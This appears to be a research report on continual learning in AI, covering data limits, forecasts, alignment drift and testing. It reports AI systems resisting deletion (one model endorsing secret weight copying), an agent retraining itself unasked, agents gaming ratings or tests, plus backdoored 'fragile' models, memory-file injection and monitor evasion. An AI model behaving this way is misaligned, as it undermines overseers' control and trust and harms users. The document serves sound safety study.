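A model that learns after deployment needs tasks to learn from, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about whether a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion. Both sides accept that today's models need far more data than people do, but they disagree about how soon AI researchers could reduce that need and whether they could do it with data made inside a data centre.

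In a 2026 article for Forethought, Davidson argues that a shortage would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. In his central argument, he distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both. So AI researchers could develop a more efficient learning method on digital tasks, check that it transfers between very different tasks, and then apply it to other work. At that point, 1,000 people in each job would supply over 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

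He expects two slowdowns along the way. He calls the first a paradigm tax. Models learned today's AI techniques from millions of blog posts, tutorials and code files. When AI invents a new technique, there is no such material, and a handful of papers wouldn't be enough for a system that learns slowly. So an AI that matches human researchers on existing techniques might fall behind them on its own inventions. The second slowdown comes when AI needs better training data than human experts can produce. Companies can no longer just pay experts for demonstrations, so AI has to construct better examples itself, which takes more thinking and computing.

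Davidson thinks each of these makes every step harder by about the same amount, so the steps still get shorter. In his example, the explosion takes six months instead of four to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, then one and a half months instead of one to reach superintelligence. He would be surprised if data problems made the explosion last more than twice as long.

The sceptics doubt the first step. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, told the publication Transformer that AI research itself depends on skills that take real experience to learn, such as judging which experiments are worth running. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, so there is no data to train on. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail.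 He expects such delays to add up to several years. He also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing new paradigms.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI labs, says a shortage of human experts severely limits the work. For one project on attacks against AI models, he says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". Transformer also describes a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit the speed of each round of learning.

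Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI already has an efficient learning method. Davidson's argument works well once it does, and Reed's objections apply mostly to the time before that. A reader of Davidson's Forethought article argued that good research judgement on a moving frontier has to come from few examples, so an accelerating explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. If that's right, the explosion requires continual learning, and the paradigm tax is a continual learning problem too, since the AI has to learn a technique that its pretraining never covered.

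Access to data is also a commercial problem. Many companies think their data sets them apart from competitors, and AI firms currently win customers by promising never to train on it. Davidson illustrates how this could persist with three imaginary sandwich companies that earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third now controls something scarce and takes $4. Splitting the $9 equally would give each company only $3, so each has a reason to hold out. He still expects deals, such as ones in which an AI trained on a company's data works only for that company. Such a deal would let an AI learn that company's work but prevent the pooling that Patel describes.

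If models could learn on the job, some of their training before release would be unnecessary. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies are trying to train skills such as web browsing and spreadsheet work into their models in advance, which is pointless if the models will soon learn such skills themselves.

### Experiments and tests

Removing the wait for training wouldn't remove the need for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to describe how the two main inputs combine:

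*software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45*

If AI made research labour ten times as productive and computing stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Researchers need computing to find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most recent gains, still describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

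Companies would free up some computing if they no longer needed large final training runs, but probably not enough to make a big difference. Transformer reports that most research and development computing goes to producing data and to internal research, not to final runs. If final runs use less than half of the total, dropping them would less than double the computing available for everything else. By Tadepalli's formula, that would speed up software progress by at most 37%.

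Many of the experiments are also training runs. A company can test a new prompt in minutes, but to find out whether a new architecture works, it has to train a model with that architecture. Some improvements show their full value only in large runs, so small, quick experiments can miss most of it. In an example with invented numbers from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

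This could matter a great deal to the theory. In his article on data, Davidson supposes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computing stopped growing. That would halve *r*, lowering his central estimate from 1.25 to about 0.6, and progress would no longer accelerate. He wrote that this could very plausibly block an explosion. In his November 2026 article on scale-dependent algorithms, he concludes that the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so little of the measured progress would depend on their growth. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed to settle the question.

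Even if training took no time, a company that needed three weeks to test each release could release only about 17 models a year. This limits public releases more than the research loop, because a company can use a new model internally before the release tests are finished. Davidson's models leave out testing time, so a company that tested each AI model before letting it do research would move more slowly than they predict.

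### What the forecasts assume

A prominent recent forecast barely depends on continual learning. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

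Their largest single piece of evidence is METR's estimate for Anthropic, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They take this to mean that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Extrapolating from recent trends gives dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their own model, restricted to the cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if they add a constraint from May 2026. They also use a toy model by Davidson, which points to 2027 too. Their list of methods doesn't include continual learning.

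The evidence behind the 1.7 figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Tadepalli also disputes AI's share of the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic would have increased its research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that, counting this increase, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The forecast seems to have reached 1.7 by raising two to the power of AI's share, 0.8. With a share below half, the same calculation gives less than about 1.4.

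*AI 2027* includes continual learning. One of its authors, replying to Patel's essay in 2025, described a gradual path in which the developers of its fictional AI add weekly and later daily fine-tuning runs, using a growing amount of real-world data from the AI's work. He expected clumsy methods in early 2027 and better ones by the middle of the year. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, and the scenario's author gave even odds by the end of 2028.

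The author reasoned that automated research would speed up the invention of better learning methods, so an advance expected in 2032 could come years earlier. Greenblatt, whose timelines were close to Patel's, also expected fully automated AI research to arrive before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans. In both views, continual learning as good as a person's is more likely to result from an intelligence explosion than to start one, and the first automated researchers would come from ordinary training runs.

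## Do models stay aligned as their weights change in use?

An aligned model behaves as its developers intend, which includes being honest and declining harmful requests. In several experiments, ordinary-looking updates made models refuse less often or give hostile answers on subjects that the training never covered. These laboratory experiments show that alignment can change as a model learns other things, but none followed a commercial model through months of live updates.

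### Why safety training is exposed

Developers add most refusals and values during post-training, by adjusting the same weights that hold a model's grammar and coding skill. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that "safety weights" are not separate from "capability weights", so an update that overwrites an old skill can overwrite a refusal too. Safety behaviour may be easier to lose, because developers add it late in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier findings that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in fine-tuning, while behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust.

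The Initiative's hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, shows how this could happen without an attack. CodeBot learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses to help with a software exploit, a user replies that he is a security professional who needs it for a test. Many such users are telling the truth. If the updates reward responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns to give way when users object, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

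The Initiative ran no experiment, but some invented numbers show the mechanism. Suppose a satisfied user earns CodeBot a reward of 1 and a dissatisfied one earns 0. Users are always satisfied when it gives way, and 20% are satisfied when it holds firm. Let *p* be the chance that it gives way. Reinforcement learning changes *p* through an underlying score, *s*:

*p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))*

*new s = old s + learning rate × p × (1 − p) × (1 − 0.2)*

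With a learning rate of 1 and a starting *p* of 5%, *p* passes 10% after 15 updates and 50% after 32. The change is slow at first because CodeBot rarely gives way and so rarely earns the reward for it.

The formula doesn't include the share of users who are telling the truth. A criminal who gets a working exploit is just as satisfied as a professional, so the erosion would happen even if half of the users were lying. To prevent it, the developer needs another signal that certain requests should be refused. Cursor's Composer drifted similarly when it learned to ask questions instead of risking bad edits, although that only wasted users' time.

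### Agents that improve themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest experiments on this problem. It uses "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended harmful results, and it tests four things an agent can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Shao and colleagues compared models before and after self-training changed their weights. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks and then solves them, and in another, AgentGen, a model generates practice environments. All of the models scored lower on safety tests after self-training, although the data they had written for themselves contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero's training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten, and found that its safety declined gradually.

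Some of the starting models were base models, which have had little safety training to lose. A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and practises on its recent failures. It gives clearer evidence of safety erosion. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

The memory and workflow tests did not change the models' weights. In the memory test, a coding model with 480 billion weights worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. The researchers then put the strategies in its prompt and asked it to write malicious code. In the workflow test, a program rearranged the steps of a coding system to improve its scores. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed one, even when the detail made malicious code more effective.

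| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

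The researchers tried to fix the weights with a short round of safety training. For memory, they told the model to treat its notes as references, not rules, and for the workflow, they added a safety instruction to the selection step. All three fixes helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. In 40 invented cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past actions and the ratings they earned. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good ratings even though this harmed the user or the business. They never did this without the records. The researchers designed the cases to contain tempting shortcuts, so the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practice. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then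 granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating for it and began to behave much worse.

The tool tests are weaker evidence of misevolution. Agents made or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and the best model rejected only 7.28% of outside software with hidden malicious code. Prompting that model to check the software first raised its rejection rate to 69.0%. But the tests had no earlier, safer version of the agent for comparison, so they show poor security practices, not that the models had become worse.

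Written memory is easier to undo than changes to a model's weights, but it isn't necessarily safer. In these tests, the largest drop in refusals came from notes.

Agents may also start a weight update themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, a coding agent doing routine software maintenance retrained and replaced its own model without being instructed to.

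### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues report experiments, first released in 2025, in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same training.

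Training on the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Emergent misalignment also differs from lost refusals. The models trained on insecure code mostly still declined openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't become hostile elsewhere. A developer who tested only refusals after each update could therefore miss emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately from refusals, and reports that the cause is still disputed. One explanation is that training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. Other proposed causes are the intent the data implies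 and the training process itself.

Later studies differ on how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the 20% figure came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, twice each with different random settings, and compared the results on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned with insecure code both times. Three others did so once.

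This offers little reassurance to the companies most likely to use continual learning, because their main models, such as Cursor's Composer 2, are probably large enough to be affected. Models that started out better aligned also lost more alignment. The size threshold may apply only to training on insecure code, because other kinds of data have caused the effect in much smaller models.

Schreiber and Goldstein report more encouraging results on prevention. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. By stopping training at the right moment, they avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the new skill on average. Betley and colleagues had followed a model with 32 billion weights through training and doubted that early stopping would work. Early stopping is harder in a service that learns continuously, because each batch of sessions adds more training on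 the same kinds of task. The developer would have to find a new stopping point for every update.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect sensitive to small details of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

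### When the lesson is a single fact

Companies are unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but teaching models new facts is the most obvious use of continual learning. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that training on facts can also cause emergent misalignment if the facts contradict what the model has already learned.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on wrong answers in maths, trivia, cooking and sports, training it separately on each level of severity. In one maths problem the right answer was 108, and the wrong solutions ranged from a small slip that gave 110 to nonsense that gave 240. After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, more than 60% were, with little loss of general ability.

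Next, the researchers changed one fact at a time, as a company updating a model's knowledge might. They chose 12 recent events for which the model strongly favored the true outcome, then trained it to state a false one using two kinds of data. One kind came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the false outcome had really happened. Both versions of the trained model stated the false fact, but the coherent-world data caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

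The researchers also used the model's internal activity to estimate which statements it represented as true. The more strongly it still represented the original fact as true while stating the false one, the more misaligned it became. The relationship was close for every fact except one about Pluto. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between what the model states and what it represents as true causes the misalignment, though a correlation across a dozen facts can't prove that.

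Checking the training data didn't help much. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% and 1.2% of the false-fact examples, although they caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A method that searches the model's internal activity for traits such as dishonesty detected the falsehoods, but it couldn't identify which version would misalign the model more.

The worry for a company is that a true update may contradict what the model has already learned, such as when a familiar software library changes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that the model can't distinguish such an update from a false fact, but they tested only false facts, and no events from after the model's training. They also used only LoRA fine-tuning, on Qwen and Gemma models. If the finding holds more widely, it is another reason to teach facts through varied, connected examples, which also worked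 better in the forgetting experiments by O'Neill and colleagues.

Accepting a new fact can also change a model's behaviour. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a research group that concludes, in 2027, that some advanced AI systems are moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that stole money from its user because it had done degrading work for no pay. It sided with the AI in 38% of answers, up from almost none. In long interviews about AI welfare, it claimed to be a moral person itself, although the group's invented report covered only 11 other models. In one interview, it endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion.

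The effect didn't spread far. In five workplace scenarios, including one where the model faced shutdown, the model behaved much like the original. Broken tool calls spoiled the results of a sixth scenario. Each scenario had only four or five runs per model, so the tests could have missed rare changes.

Putting the invented report in the prompt had a larger effect on the 50 questions than training on it did. Trained facts seem harder to dislodge, however. Researchers report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that models kept facts learned from synthetic documents when challenged or after long reasoning, while models that had only read a fact in the prompt abandoned it under pressure. One model still gave 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. This persistence makes weight updates attractive, but it also makes a bad lesson harder to correct by arguing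 with the model. A learned fact can also appear in answers where it doesn't belong, which *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* calls priming.

### Three routes to changed goals

These experiments measure behaviour, but a bigger worry is that a model's goals could change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on a discussion forum, proposes three ways this could happen.

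The best-supported route to misalignment is that developers lose control over how the model generalises. Before release, a company can choose its training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour. After release, the model is trained to do well at whatever work customers give it. The essay compares this to people whose jobs change them. Someone whose pay depends on billable hours may become less honest about time, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. The experiments on self-training, insecure code and false facts support the idea that a model can learn more than its trainer meant to teach. But most of them used data researchers had built to cause trouble, so they don't show how often ordinary work would have this effect.

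The essay's next route is reflection, where its argument is mostly conjecture. The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the term value systematisation for the process of an agent coming to see its many values as special cases of a few simpler ones. His main example is a person who starts with common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about maximising welfare. An AI might do something similar when its goals conflict, such as when being helpful and being harmless point in different directions. New situations, a change in its picture of the world, or its developer could also prompt this. For example, in its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will reflect on its core values and endorse them.

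A model that keeps learning could save its conclusions from one conversation and build on them in later ones. Some of the resulting changes to its values might be improvements, as when people extend moral concern to animals, and others might be terrible. None of the experiments here showed a model reorganising its values this way. The closest case is the model that applied the moral-personhood report to itself, but it had learned that conclusion from documents rather than by reasoning. The essay notes that several researchers disagree with its view of what would trigger value systematisation.

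Goals could also spread between copies of a model through shared notes or shared weight updates. The essay cites an argument by Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on. As an indirect example, some chatbot characters have already persuaded users to post prompts that bring the same character back in other chats.

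There is also laboratory evidence that misalignment can pass from one copy of a model to another through training data that seems harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The new copy gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. Worked solutions to school maths problems also passed on the misalignment, even after filtering.

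The two-weight model from the forgetting example, *answer = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input*, shows how this is possible. Two copies of the model, a "teacher" and a "student", start with weights of 1 and 1. The teacher learns to answer 2.2 when both inputs are 1, which moves its weights to 1.1 and 1.1. The student learns only to imitate the teacher when the inputs are 1 and 0. The teacher's answer there is 1.1, so the student's *w₁* rises to 1.1. When both inputs are 1, a case the student never trained on, its answer is now 2.1, halfway between its original answer of 2 and the teacher's 2.2.

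If the student had started with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the same training would have lowered *w₁* to 1.1 and the student's answer to the unseen task from 2 to 1.6, away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where the trait passed on only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. They also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher.

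Copies of one commercial model have this kind of shared origin. If a company pooled the copies' experience by training a central model on text the copies had written, a trait in some of them could reach all of them without any suspicious text in the data. Traits did not transfer when a model only read the data in its prompt, at least in tests with animal preferences. Shared notes can still pass on goals openly, but people can read them. The experiment doesn't show that a model would try to spread its goals, which remains a conjecture.

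### Ways to keep a learning model aligned

The essay mainly proposes repeating character training, which teaches a model the values and personality its developer wants. A company that updates a model every day could do a little of this training before each release, much as Cursor runs its tests in each cycle. Some evidence supports this. Betley and colleagues describe work in which training on a few good examples noticeably reduced emergent misalignment, even when the examples came from an unrelated narrow task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also cites several ways to realign a model quickly.

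But a quick repair may be shallow. The safety training that Shao and colleagues tried recovered only about three percentage points. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a finding that such repairs don't carry over beyond chat-like conversations, a serious limitation for agents that mostly write code and use tools. The results in *An Emergent Mirage* also suggest that daily character training and daily lessons from users could work against each other.

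A model that starts out better aligned can still lose that advantage when its weights change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different data, including one that had seen extra material about well-behaved AI. That model was less misaligned to begin with, but all four became misaligned to a similar degree after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports tips.

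Another proposal is to make updates what the essay calls bounded and legible, which means limiting how far they can move a model and keeping them in a form people can read. A monitor could then check a text file for changed goals, and an operator could remove the memories if the agent drifted too far. For updates to weights, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests separating stable parts of the network, which would hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn in use. This is still a proposal, and it would require developers to know where safety behaviour sits in a network and to stop the changing parts from overriding it.

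Readable memory has its own problems. The notes that halved refusals in the test by Shao and colleagues were plain-text strategies for fixing software, and a reader might have seen nothing wrong with them. An agent whose whole personality sits in a few files would also be easier to copy than one that needs its own weights. The essay still favors readable updates, but it predicts that competition will push companies away from them if models with unlimited weight updates turn out to be much more capable. It suggests that companies might keep such models mostly internal and release tested snapshots.

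Continual learning could also help with alignment. A developer who sees a model misbehave in a new situation could correct the model itself within a day, whereas the usual fix today is to add a line to its instructions. Monitors could check a model's memories as well as its reasoning and actions. A model with a good record of its past work could also explain its decisions better, provided it was honest. One reader added that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its preferences better than its answers do, and thought the essay should have discussed wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. Those behind the essay replied that continual learning does make wireheading more likely.

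## How can a model that keeps changing be tested, approved and supervised?

Nearly all safety testing of AI models assumes that the model people use is the one the testers examined. In the usual procedure, as described by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government institute receives a model, M, tests it and reports the results, and the developer then releases M. If M learns in use, people will soon be using changed versions, M′ and then M″, while the report still describes M.

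How quickly the report goes out of date depends on the kind of update. Each persistent update that everyone shares, like Cursor's, replaces the tested model. The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that if each user's copy learns separately, there will be at least as many models as users. With temporary updates, every session starts from the tested weights, but the weights change as the model reads a long document, and testers can't try every document.

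Written memory causes a milder version of the same problem. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration in which Cisco researchers put malicious instructions into the memory file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instructions silently changed its behaviour in later sessions and other projects, although its weights stayed the same. Testers could test a model with a large invented memory, but the safety researcher Alex Mallen notes that it is hard to fake months of events that led to one another.

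### The last-mover advantage

Developers do much of their safety training near the end of the process, so there is little later training to overwrite it. Some safety researchers call this a last-mover advantage. With continual learning, what the model learns in use comes later still and could overwrite the safety training. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* adds that many alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model.

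The company can repeat some safety training before each update, but later learning can also undo other protections. One is data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from the pretraining text. A model that learns in use could pick up that material later. A malicious user could also supply it one document at a time, which is harder to spot than a harmful dataset uploaded all at once for fine-tuning.

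A company can also use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. This works best if the stronger model can't learn how the monitor judges. If the monitor's verdicts get into the data the stronger model learns from, training will teach it to satisfy the monitor, which is sometimes easier than behaving well. The company therefore has to keep the verdicts out of that data. It also has to keep the monitor's weights fixed.

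### Two models that give the same answers

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no amount of black-box testing, in which testers see only a model's answers, can show whether the model is safe to start updating. Two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still behave very differently after the same harmless update.

A tiny model shows how. It takes two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*. An ordinary question has inputs 1 and 0, a forbidden question has inputs 0 and 1, and an answer of 0 to the forbidden question counts as a refusal. The model first computes two internal values, *h₁* and *h₂*, and then

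*answer = v₁ × h₁ + v₂ × h₂*

with *v₁* at 1 and *v₂* at 0. In both versions of the model, *h₁* equals *x₁*. In the safe version, *h₂* equals *x₂*. In the fragile version, *h₂* equals *x₁* + 10*x₂*. Because *v₂* is 0, neither version uses *h₂*, and the two always give the same answer.

Each version now takes one training step on the ordinary question, with a target of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for *v₂* depends on *h₂*, which for that question is 0 in the safe version and 1 in the fragile one. So *v₂* stays at 0 in the safe version and rises to 0.1 in the fragile one. On the forbidden question, the fragile version's *h₂* is 10, so its answer jumps to 1.

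| Version | Ordinary question, before | Ordinary question, after | Forbidden question, before | Forbidden question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Fragile | 1 | 1.31 | 0 | 1 |

The general proof does the same thing with matrices. If a network's last two layers are *W₁* and *W₂*, anyone can rewrite them without changing any answer:

*W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x*

The matrix *A* cancels out when the network answers a question, but not when its gradients are computed. By choosing *A* carefully, Bakman and colleagues could make one training step produce any forbidden answer they wanted. Wider layers can hide more of these answers. According to a short summary by Bakman and colleagues, a single update to a network with a hidden layer of width *h* can bring out up to *h* − 1 chosen forbidden answers.

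The proof covers one gradient step that changes only the last two layers, with squared error as the loss, though Bakman and colleagues say it extends to many other losses. It also needs some technical conditions:

- The model must make some error on the new data, since otherwise nothing would change.
- The new data and the forbidden question must overlap to some degree as inputs, a condition that the tiny model happens to manage without.
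- The network's internal representations of the two must not lie along the same line.

The most important limit is that *A* has to suit the particular update. The theorem proves that a good model has a bad twin for any planned update, but not that developers are likely to produce the twin by accident.

To test whether real language models could hide behaviour this way, the researchers built fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model to respond safely with its current weights but harmfully after one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They also tested the effect of one step on other harmless data. The table shows the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that neither model saw in this training.

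| Model | Before the step | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (general instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the original, so a customer comparing the two on this test would have picked the wrong one. The method also made honesty fragile, and the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% after one step because it had started giving false answers.

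A training step on school maths, which looks little like Alpaca, triggered much less of the hidden behaviour, and the method failed with a learning rate ten times smaller. Unlike the twins in the proof, the fragile language models didn't match the originals on every question, so a broad enough test could in principle catch them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. The more realistic worry is that a supplier will plant the behaviour on purpose in a model that someone else will go on training.

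*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion, that a certificate for a model's present behaviour doesn't cover the learner that will produce its later versions. Testers can still examine the weights or the update rule, or train a copy of the model on realistic practice updates and test the result. One practice update would reveal the problem in the tiny model, but the maths results suggest that practice updates need to resemble the real ones.

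### Testing every update

The obvious safeguard is to test each new version before anyone uses it, as Cursor does with its automated suites. This works well for common failures. If a model refuses 99% of some kind of harmful request and an update lowers that to 98%, testers need about 2,300 responses from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which a computer can collect within hours.

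Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model gives no harmful answers in *n* tests, testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 answers, they need about 300,000 answers without that failure for each kind of failure and each update.

Frequent updates also produce many false alarms. A model updated every five hours would get about 1,750 updates a year. If all of them were harmless, a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates would still flag about 88. If the developer ran 50 independent tests of this kind on each update, 92% of harmless updates would fail at least one. The developer would have to loosen the thresholds, which would let through small losses that can add up over many updates.

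Expert testing can't keep up. People looking for unexpected dangers need time to learn how a model behaves. If a company updated its model every five hours, a three-week examination would span about 100 updates, and the testers' report would describe a version no longer in use.

A company could run quick tests on every update and a full examination on an occasional snapshot, but users would spend weeks with versions that had passed only the quick tests. If the company released only the fully examined snapshots, the public would again have to wait for periodic releases to get any improvements.

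Testing a learning model can also change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that if the model learns from its test sessions, it may learn to pass tests rather than to be safe. Developers can leave those sessions out of the training data, but the model might still learn from other sources what a test looks like. For example, it might learn that testers write more formally than customers, and behave more cautiously when it recognises a test.

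Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a model changes as it learns, as well as its current state. Evaluators would put a copy through a long series of simulated sessions, some with hostile users, and train a second model to predict how a given set of experiences will change the first model's behaviour. A circuit breaker would pause learning when the predictions stopped being accurate. They acknowledge that this may fail if tiny differences in experience lead to very different models. The same system might also settle into any of several patterns of behaviour, and a simulation might find only one.

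*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests testing chatbots that people use for months by varying the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It adds that simulated users can show whether a chatbot keeps up a risky pattern, but not whether a real person would become dependent on it.

### Limiting and recording the changes

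The Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would keep a model within a set distance of the version that testers approved and require a new evaluation if it moved further away. Choosing how to measure that distance is difficult, because the distance between weights is easy to calculate but can mislead. In the tiny model, the training step moved the safe version's weights by a total of 0.14 and the fragile version's by 0.17, and only the fragile version stopped refusing. A limit on weight distance would have separated the two only if it fell between those numbers, which is unlikely unless it was chosen for this case.

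Comparing behaviour is better. A developer can give both versions the same prompts and measure how much their next-token probabilities differ. But the average difference can be tiny even if an update completely changes the answer to one prompt in 10,000. A tight limit on the difference also prevents useful learning, since a model that has learned something has to answer some questions differently. Whatever the measure, developers should compare the model with the last approved version, not just the previous update.

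Some safety researchers have suggested limiting how far an updated model can diverge from the approved version while it answers. The approved version would run alongside it and take over once the two had diverged by a set amount. The limit might teach the updated model to differ only where its new lessons matter most. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model that keeps learning while in use, and running two models takes more computing power.

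Logs of what the model learned, and when, also help investigators work out whether a harmful act came from the original training or from something later. For temporary updates, a company might only need to store the starting weights and the text, because repeating the calculation would in principle reproduce the adapted model. But investigators can't tell what a model took from its training data just by reading a log of it. The numbers that passed on misalignment in the experiment by Cloud and colleagues looked harmless, and two content filters missed nearly all the false facts that made models worse in the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. Useful logs would also contain a great deal of customers' private work.

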